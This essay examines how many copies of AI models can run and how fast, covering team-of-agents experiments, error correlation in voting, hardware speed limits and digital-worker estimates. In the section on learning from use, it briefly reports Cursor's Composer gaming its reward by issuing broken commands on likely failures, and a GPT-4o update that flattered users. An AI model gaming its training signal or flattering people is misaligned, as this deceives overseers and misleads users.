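A few products already keep training on data from their own use, and recommendation systems were the first to do so. In 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described one that sends parts of its updated model about once a minute to the machines serving users. Such a system learns which videos people watch, a much narrower task than learning how to do a job.

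Among language models, the clearest cases come from Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. The company trains it by rewarding suggestions that users accept and penalising those they reject. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather enough reactions for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

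In March 2026, Cursor reported doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. This is close to what Hinton describes. Thousands of instances work for different people, one trainer learns from the results, and every instance has the new weights the same day. However, the model learns only from the signals the company collects, such as whether an edit stays in the code. Cursor found that Composer had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company had been leaving attempts with broken commands out of the scoring.

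When copies pool what they learn, bad lessons spread as fast as good ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. It had gone out to hundreds of millions of users by the time OpenAI withdrew it days later.

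## Experiments on whether more copies and faster running get more done

An owner with spare chips can run more instances of a model or run one instance faster. More instances are the obvious choice for translating a thousand unrelated contracts, because no instance has to wait for another. A single large job is harder to speed up by adding instances, because some of its steps depend on earlier ones.

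Sotala used Amdahl's law to compare fast minds with numerous ones. Under this law, if n copies can share a fraction f of a job, they can finish it at most 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one copy. If they can share 95% of the job, a thousand copies can finish it at most about 19.6 times as fast (1 / (0.05 + 0.00095)). The other 5% takes the same time however many copies there are, so adding copies can never make the job more than 20 times as fast.

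| Share of the job that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Real teams should fall short of these numbers because the formula leaves out the time copies spend agreeing on who does what and fixing parts that don't fit together.

### Dividing a job among agents

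Most experiments use agents, which are instances that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on programming jobs made up of 20 small tasks. The most divisible jobs had 18 independent tasks, while the least divisible had 16 that depended on one another. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance, so the agents had little to negotiate.

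The median speed-up on the most divisible jobs was 2.2, significantly below the law's limit of 3.6 for a team of five. The least divisible jobs gained almost nothing. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly below the limit, so some of the shortfall may be due to the other two models rather than to teamwork itself.

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), measured quality instead of time. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models and up to four agents. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent it was compared with.

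| Task | Single agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, before a lead agent combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had no parts that agents could usefully work on separately. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already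 see, and their messages used up the budget.

Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents. That average depends on which tasks the researchers chose, so the spread of results matters more. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is a rough guide at best.

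With a fixed budget, every agent added to a team leaves less for the others, but someone who can copy a model onto idle chips doesn't face that constraint. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, let teams spend more. Their agents had to rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg, using only a working copy of each program and its documentation. Teams of four or five workers under a lead agent scored higher than a single agent, but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long to finish.

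Much of the benefit came from exploring the original program before writing code. A lead that delegated only this planning stage to its workers scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the result, but adding programmers or testers beyond four workers did little. More programmers split the program into more files, which the lead then had to fit together. On another benchmark, where the files were already laid out, programming was the best stage to delegate.

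*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) shows the same pattern in rebuilding a Python library. Four agents raised the pass rate from one agent's 3.5% to 31.7%, but took 4.6 times as long. On an easier library, where one agent already passed every test, four took 15% longer and gained nothing. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that going from 64 to 256 agents left quality unchanged, with about 45% of the 256 idle.

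### Many attempts at the same job

Each copy can also attempt the whole job, and the owner can keep the best result. This takes no co-ordination but needs a reliable way to score the results.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 automatically scored tasks, including making GPU code faster, formalising a mathematical proof and finding a way to break into a web browser. Each agent used a model with 27 billion weights and ran for 12 hours. The first 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

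This follows from the statistics of taking a maximum. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly:

best score = μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The approximation is good only for large N. Calculated exactly, the best of ten attempts averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million only about 4.9. The best result from a thousand copies of a model is therefore an unusually good attempt by that same model, which may not be enough if the model almost never gets near a solution.

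Letting agents share what they find raises the average score. Wang and colleagues also put agents in teams of ten with a shared forum, where they could post notes and read each other's. Ten teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On the mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19 for the best separate agent.

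The trend did not continue with bigger teams. On the four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, it scored below ten teams of ten every time, and below a team of 64. On two of them, it also scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Large groups tend to settle on one approach, and a single team gets only one chance to pick a good one. The gains from teamwork also shrank on easy tasks when the researchers switched to a stronger model, which could reach the top score alone.

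AI research may be among the harder tasks to speed up by running more copies. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one by 21% on a programming-contest problem but did no better than one on nanochat-autoresearch, the benchmark's AI research task. One result with four agents is too little to generalise from.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

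Most work has no automatic scorer, but an owner can still ask many copies the same question and take the most common answer. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 copies, 2% with 101, and almost never with 1,001.

Voting helped early language models. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shrinks as models get better at answering on the first try.

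Copies of one model do not make independent errors, because they have the same weights and differ only through the random choice of tokens and small differences in rounding. A large vote among them selects the answer the model gives most often. This removes occasional errors, but if the most common answer to a question is wrong, a thousand copies will get it wrong more reliably than one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that voting cannot reduce the error rate below the share of such questions.

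Some models hardly vary from run to run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes models that vote on people's behalf. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve accuracy for the groups that the models represented worst.

Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3%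 of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

A standard formula converts such similarity into an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. People share misconceptions too, so a thousand human forecasters are worth only about three to ten independent ones, while a thousand AI forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.3. Copies of a single model would probably be worth even less, since those three models had different weights.

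The discount applies when copies judge the same question or check one another's work, but not when they do separate tasks, so a thousand copies can still translate a thousand contracts. But if the model misunderstands a legal term, all thousand translations may contain the same error, and a copy that proofreads them is likely to miss it. A thousand human translators would make more varied mistakes, and some would notice the problem.

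Nitarach (2026) argues in a competition report, *Model Capability Dominates*, that shared errors are less of a problem in mathematics. Nitarach took a vote among eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems. Single attempts were right about 69% of the time and the votes 79%, averaged over 21 runs. Nitarach reports that wrong answers were scattered over many different numbers, which would let the right answer win without a majority.

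Nitarach also calculated the correlation between attempts and found it negative in all 19 cases. This is not evidence, because the formula compares the attempts at a problem with their own average, and so gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts whatever the answers were. For eight attempts, that is always −0.14. The improvement from 69% to 79% is real, but the best vote still got 42 of the 50 problems right, while the model found the right answer to about 45 within 20 attempts.

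In the same report's tests of copies sharing one chip, a smaller model scored 31 with eight attempts per problem and 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time. Eight copies of the larger model scored 39.

### What limits the speed of one instance

A chip has to read a model's weights from its main memory again for every token, because its fastest memory is far too small to hold them. Many models use only some of their weights for each token. These are the active weights, and they set a limit on speed:

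tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active weights × bytes per weight)

A model with 50 billion active weights at one byte each has to read 50 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second can therefore generate at most 160 tokens per second for one user. Eight such chips, each reading an eighth of the weights, could reach 1,280 if they never had to wait for one another.

The chips do have to wait for one another, because each computes only part of every layer and they must combine their results before going on. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds among a small number of chips and 1.5 microseconds among more than 16. If the 50-billion-weight model has 100 layers, exchanges among eight chips add 60 microseconds to the reading time of 781 microseconds, and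 the limit falls to about 1,190 tokens per second. With 128 chips, reading takes only 49 microseconds, but the exchanges take 450. The limit is then about 2,000 tokens per second, so sixteen times as many chips run the model only 1.7 times as fast.

Davies and colleagues conclude that future hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens per second for each user of a large model. Reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

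Real machines can fall well below these limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with seven or eight billion weights, serving one user at a time. An L4, a cheap Nvidia chip, used 81% of its memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 used 27%. The H100 read each batch of weights so quickly that it spent much of its time waiting for an ordinary processor to send the next instruction. Better software could reduce this waiting, and larger models probably lose less time to it because each instruction keeps the chip busy for longer.

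Speculative decoding gets around the limit of one token per reading of the weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that this made a model two to three times as fast without changing the quality of its output. The gain depends on how often the small model's predictions are right.

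### Current speeds and what they cost

In early 2026, companies typically served their leading models at 50 to 150 tokens per second. Smaller models on carefully tuned hardware run much faster. In 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured about 1,000 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active weights, on eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. It measured about 2,500 on dinner-plate-sized chips from Cerebras.

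Cerebras and similar companies keep the weights in memory on the chip. This memory, called SRAM, is far faster than the kind GPUs use but takes up much more room. One design that Davies and colleagues modelled reads 117 terabytes per second but holds only 512 megabytes, so a 50-gigabyte model would need about 100 of these chips. The company Taalas went further and built the eight billion weights of a small model into the circuits of a chip. In February 2026 it announced a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second. Each further copy of a model made this way needs another chip from the factory, because the owner can't load it onto other machines as a file, and a new version needs a new chip design.

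Ordinary hardware produces less text in total when it runs one instance at high speed than when it runs many instances more slowly. The chips can use one reading of the weights for a whole batch of instances, so running a single instance leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Davies and colleagues estimate that 128 chips with current memory could run one instance of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 at 776 tokens per second, or about 12,000 instances at 28 tokens per second each. The single instance would be 28 times as fast as each of the 12,000, but together they would produce over 400 times as much text.

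Which choice finishes a job sooner depends on how much of the job the copies can divide among themselves (Amdahl's law). If they can divide 95% of it, the 12,000 instances work 20 times as fast as one slow instance, which is still slower than the single fast one. The 12,000 finish first only if they can divide more than about 96% of the job, even if co-ordination takes no time. For separate jobs, the 12,000 are always better.

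This trade-off affects what customers pay. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price. Services whose output is read by people need less speed. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives their usual target as 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second, which is slow enough to allow large batches.

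The limit on running speed rises with memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs rose 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, or 33% a year, enough to double the speed of a fixed model every two and a half years. From the H100 in 2022 to the Rubin GPU in 2026, bandwidth rose about 60% a year. But developers have used some of the added bandwidth to run larger models, and many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a faster model may still take longer to reply.

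A faster instance may also run out of ideas sooner. Wang and colleagues compared agents that worked for six and for twelve hours on one machine learning task, and the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. An instance running at twice the speed would presumably reach the six-hour score in three hours, but gain only 0.7 points by working for the full six. Two agents that worked for six hours and shared notes gained 5.4 points.

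### Comparison with human speeds

People speak at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240, or roughly 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. A model writing 160 tokens per second is 48 times as fast as speech and 30 times as fast as reading. The small model on Taalas's chip writes about 5,000 times as fast as a person speaks, though it can't do most of the work an educated adult can.

Thought is harder to measure than speech. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only choices that affect the outcome of the task. For a typist, this includes which keys they press, but not how hard they press them or whether they blink. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and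 English carries roughly one bit per character, which gives 10 bits per second.

Other measurements are similar. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits per second. Psychologists have looked for a constant rate of human information processing since the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment by Hick in which people's reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of options, as it would if they processed information at a fixed rate.

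A token of English carries about four bits by the same measure, so a model writing 160 tokens per second produces about 640 bits per second, 64 times the human figure. This ratio is close to the one for speech because both compare output.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the 10-bit estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does, such as constantly adjusting the muscles to keep the body upright. The senses also take in far more than 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives Zheng and Meister's figure of 1.6 billion bits per second for the light-sensitive cones of one eye. The low estimate is reasonable for how quickly people make deliberate choices, but it is a poor guide to how much processing goes into each choice, since a mathematician may think for an hour before writing one line.

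Comparing the time taken for whole tasks avoids some of this difficulty. Nitarach's system had about 340 seconds per problem on a single GPU, while contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have an average of 90 minutes, about 16 times as long. The comparison is somewhat biased in the system's favor, because contestants have to write proofs and the system only had to give a number.

These ratios are all far below the ones that writers derive from hardware frequencies. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. They infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times as fast as people, given enough hardware. They also expect each further increase in speed to cost more as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

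Comparing a chip's clock frequency with a neuron's firing rate is misleading because a clock cycle and a neuron's firing contribute very different amounts to thinking. A chip that runs at two billion cycles per second and writes 160 tokens per second goes through 12.5 million cycles for each token, and spends many of them waiting for memory. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, so the chip's frequency is hundreds of millions of times higher, but it produces words only about 50 times as fast as a person. Billions of neurons work at once, and the brain stores each synapse's strength where it uses it, so it has no weights to fetch.

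A different design could narrow that gap, and chips that store a model's weights on the chip itself have begun to do so. So Shulman and Bostrom's estimate may be right for some future machine, but it does not follow from clock speeds.

### Work that waits on the outside world

Amdahl's law applies to running speed as well as to the number of copies, because thinking faster does not shorten the time spent waiting. Suppose a software engineer spends a quarter of each project waiting for programs to compile, tests to finish and colleagues to reply. An instance that thinks 100 times as fast as the engineer but has to wait just as long would finish the project 3.9 times as fast, and one that thinks a million times as fast would finish it only about four times as fast.

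Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. Suppose the first design takes two years and each generation doubles the researchers' speed. The designs then take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, and any number of generations would fit into four years. But if a factory needs six months to build each generation, building ten generations takes five years. Sotala names the need to physically build computers as one of the things that could stop the process.

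Running more copies can reduce some delays that running faster cannot. A cell culture that needs a week to grow takes a week however fast the researcher thinks, but a hundred instances can run a hundred independent experiments in that week if they have enough laboratories. More copies can't shorten a series of experiments in which each result determines what to try next. In AI research, many experiments are training runs, which need the same chips that the instances run on, so adding instances can leave fewer chips for experiments.

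People can be a bottleneck too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents do the routine parts of a task and a person must make the new decisions. If those decisions make up 10% of the original work, even an unlimited number of agents can speed up the task only tenfold. The person could instead use the agents to take on more routine projects. The model assumes that new decisions stay with people, and the limit would rise if AI systems took over some of them. But where a law or a customer requires a human signature, the work has to wait for someone to read it at about four words a second.

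## How many copies run today and what they accomplish

Because copying is so quick, the number of running instances depends mainly on the supply of chips. AI companies don't publish full counts. Outsiders estimate them from the hardware, and usually convert the result into "digital workers", the number of people who would get through the same amount of work:

tokens per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400

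digital workers = tokens per day / tokens per human workday

One instance can count as several digital workers, because it can run all night and write faster than a person thinks. At 50 tokens per second, an instance writes 4.3 million tokens a day. If a person's workday is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, that instance counts as 18 digital workers.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It estimated daily tokens in two ways. First, it inferred from press reports that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips, which could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for idle capacity. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method multiplied about four billion daily ChatGPT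 messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second. That is equivalent to 4.4 million instances if each writes 50 tokens per second.

The researchers then estimated how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a word of human thought, so they also looked at software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A workday would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have had only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

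Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a given amount of human work, a number that nobody knows well and that changes from task to task. A model translates a page with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts, but it may write a million tokens on a hard bug and still fail to fix it.

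An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, OpenAI's chips would have matched only about 116,000 brains. This method assumes that software needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job, but current models clearly need less for the jobs they can do.

More recent evidence on tokens per workday comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has published the cost of doing some of its analysts' tasks, such as building financial models, with Claude Opus 4.7. Eight hours of such work seems to cost about $7 to $30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at the firm's estimated average price of about a dollar per million. This looks like more than Epoch allowed, but nearly all of it is input, much of which the agent rereads at every step. The firm's programming agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. If the analysts' agents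 have the same ratio, a workday takes only 23,000 to 100,000 written tokens. Typical work probably needs more, because the firm chose examples that went well.

### How many instances the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce if they all ran one model. The calculation uses Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It covers 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

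The model takes up 500 gigabytes of a rack's memory, and the rack's processors can read the whole model in about 0.9 milliseconds. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input, adding users to the batch raises the rack's output until the batch reaches about 870. Beyond that, the arithmetic units have no spare capacity, and a bigger batch only slows everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 users.

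On paper, a rack could write more than 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch adjusted its model to match 111 benchmark runs on real machines, which brought this down to 400,000. It then estimated the output of all the racks together:

- 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output
- 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, typical of a programming agent
- 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long programming session

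An instance must generate about 35 tokens per second to feel acceptably fast to a user. Dividing total throughput by 35 gives 570 million instances for short requests, 170 million for typical agents, or 14 million for agents with long contexts. An agent that has been working for hours on a large program therefore uses about as much hardware as forty instances answering short questions.

Applying the different exchange rates to these totals gives the following numbers of digital workers:

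| Written tokens per workday | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Blackwell chips, 25,000-token inputs | Blackwell chips, 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 190 million | 5.2 billion | 430 million |
| 240,000 | 80 million | 2.2 billion | 180 million |
| 800,000 | 24 million | 650 million | 54 million |
| 8 million | 2.4 million | 65 million | 5.4 million |

The lower right of the table is probably the better guide to demanding work, because agents on long tasks tend to have long contexts and use many tokens. The world figures could be too high because the best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. They could also be too low, because Epoch assumed chips process every input from scratch, whereas real services save and reuse most of an agent's context.

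In a later forecast from Epoch, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. If the agents ran on cheap models instead, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly two billion. These are estimates of how many agents the hardware could run, and they don't account for whether there would be work for that many.

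### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips, and in particular of the fast memory attached to them, currently limits how many copies can run. Li and Bye based their forecast on projected shipments of this memory because it is the biggest constraint on AI chip production.

The limit is rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the world's total computing power for AI grows 3.4-fold a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It expects the number of tokens a fixed model can produce to grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. At its current growth rate, the human population would take about eighty years to double.

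Demand seems to be growing faster still. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate of the worldwide total. Both counts include small models as well as large ones, so demand for the largest models may be growing more slowly. Epoch expects a shortage, with higher prices for the best models and a shift to smaller ones for everyday use. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy times.

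Electricity is a small part of the cost of a digital worker. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts. In the long-context case it generates about 10,000 tokens per second, so a workday of 800,000 tokens takes 77 seconds and uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps 30 cents. But 3.6 billion digital workers, one for every working person, would need more than 400 gigawatts, about an eighth of the world's electricity. If the number of digital workers grew 3.4-fold a year from 54 million, it would reach 3.6 billion in three and a half years. Power could therefore replace chips as the tightest limit before long, unless each workday comes to need much less electricity. Even now, a data centre can't run its chips without a grid connection.

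Who gets the chips depends mostly on money. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. When an agent can do a job reliably at those prices, employers have a strong reason to use it. Heavy use is still expensive, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, which few other employers could afford.

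### Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best counts of agents at work come from the two companies themselves. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the internal platform its staff use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they ran around the clock, they worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Anthropic's automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents that month. If all those decisions came from this platform, each agent made about one every 80 seconds.

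Running this many agents takes little hardware. 30,000 instances of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, running at 45 tokens per second each with long contexts, would fill about 130 racks, less than 0.3% of the Blackwell racks in Epoch's count. Anthropic's models may be several times larger, but its staff could probably have run many more agents if they had had enough useful work for them, or enough time to check the results.

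Anthropic also had its own models rate how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using internal documents. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works entirely without people.

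OpenAI measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had logged fewer workdays than the staff. Tunguz (2026), an investor, suggests that this ratio may mostly reflect the length of the machines' day, since one agent per person running day and night would log about the same amount. In practice, staff run several agents at once and leave them idle at other times. Tunguz says that four at a time is typical, and that the median researcher spent only $14 a day in late March.

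Agent use is very uneven. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that the top 1% of the company's daily users were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. It also found that the median researcher's use had grown 56-fold since November 2025, compared with 13-fold in the legal department.

An hour of running time may produce a finished program or nothing usable. OpenAI had a model judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Agents that need help can still be useful, since a human colleague may also need guidance during a day's work, but the interventions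 limit how many agents one person can run. If each agent finishes a task every hour and needs ten minutes of attention per task, six agents take up all of one person's time.

Some of OpenAI's evidence is stronger than running time because it concerns what people stopped doing. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has ended its office hours for people with broken experiments. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments in August than at any time since January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

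Outside the AI companies, agents mostly write software. An Anthropic study that The Decoder described in early 2026 found them common in programming and rare elsewhere. That is changing. The number of non-developers among individual users of OpenAI's Codex rose 137-fold from a small base between August 2025 and June 2026.

### Code written and software released

Token counts grow faster than the amount of work done. Agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, process about five times as many tokens as people chatting do. But Inc. Russia reports that more than 85% of the agents' tokens are context that the model has already processed and is processing again.

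Meta's token use offers a rough test of the assumption that 240,000 tokens equal one human workday. Its employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens per workday, that would add the work of about four people for each of Meta's 85,000 employees, and the company would have been doing the work of 440,000 people. A fivefold rise in what it produced would have been hard to miss, so either a day's useful work takes far more than 240,000 tokens, or much of what the agents did was less valuable than human work.

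Counts of code have the same weakness. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, and GitHub, the site where most of them store their code, received about a billion commits in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of 14 billion a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made 4.5% of the public commits. The roughly 14-fold rise in commits almost certainly overstates the growth in useful software.

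The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Part of the gap could be delay, since code written this spring may not be released until next year. The extra code may also have gone into things that few people wanted, or testing, review and decisions about what to build may not have sped up.

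Hao He and colleagues found signs in 2025 that speed can also cause problems later. They compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more new code at first, but the increase faded within a few months, while their code stayed more complicated and set off more automatic warnings. The data come mostly from models older than today's, and today's probably write better code.

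At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done. He says some of his colleagues disagree. Even by his estimate, research output has grown much less than code output. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company.

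People are also poor judges of how much agents help them. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the gap of almost 40 points between what the programmers believed and what was measured is a good reason to prefer records of finished work to surveys.

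### How soon new models replace old ones

Shulman and Bostrom predicted that most digital minds would be only days or months old, which has been about right for leading models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 by late September, with several versions in between.

The best available model also changes often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. GPT-5 scored about 150 when it came out in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 160 in April 2026. By May, Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, had roughly caught up with GPT-5. Someone with chips but no model of their own could therefore run copies of a model close to the previous summer's best for the price of the hardware and electricity.

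AI companies train new models faster than they release them. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

Customers slow the replacement of old models. When OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o the same day, but so many people complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Businesses that have tested their software with one model want time to test the next, so Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. An update can therefore take months to reach every user, even though sending it takes seconds. A company can move its own agents to a new model as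 soon as it trusts that model.

### The AI 2027 scenario's copies

The most widely read forecast of copy numbers is *AI 2027*, a scenario about an imaginary company called OpenBrain that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. By September 2027, it runs 300,000 copies of a successor at about 50 times human thinking speed.

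Anthropic had 30,000 agents in August 2026, about a seventh of the 200,000 copies in the scenario for March 2027. If the number of agents grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips, it would double to about 60,000 by March. But a company can move chips from customers or experiments to its own agents, and running 200,000 instances of a model the size of Kimi K2.6 at today's speeds would take fewer than 900 racks. The scenario's number therefore looks achievable, even for a considerably larger model.

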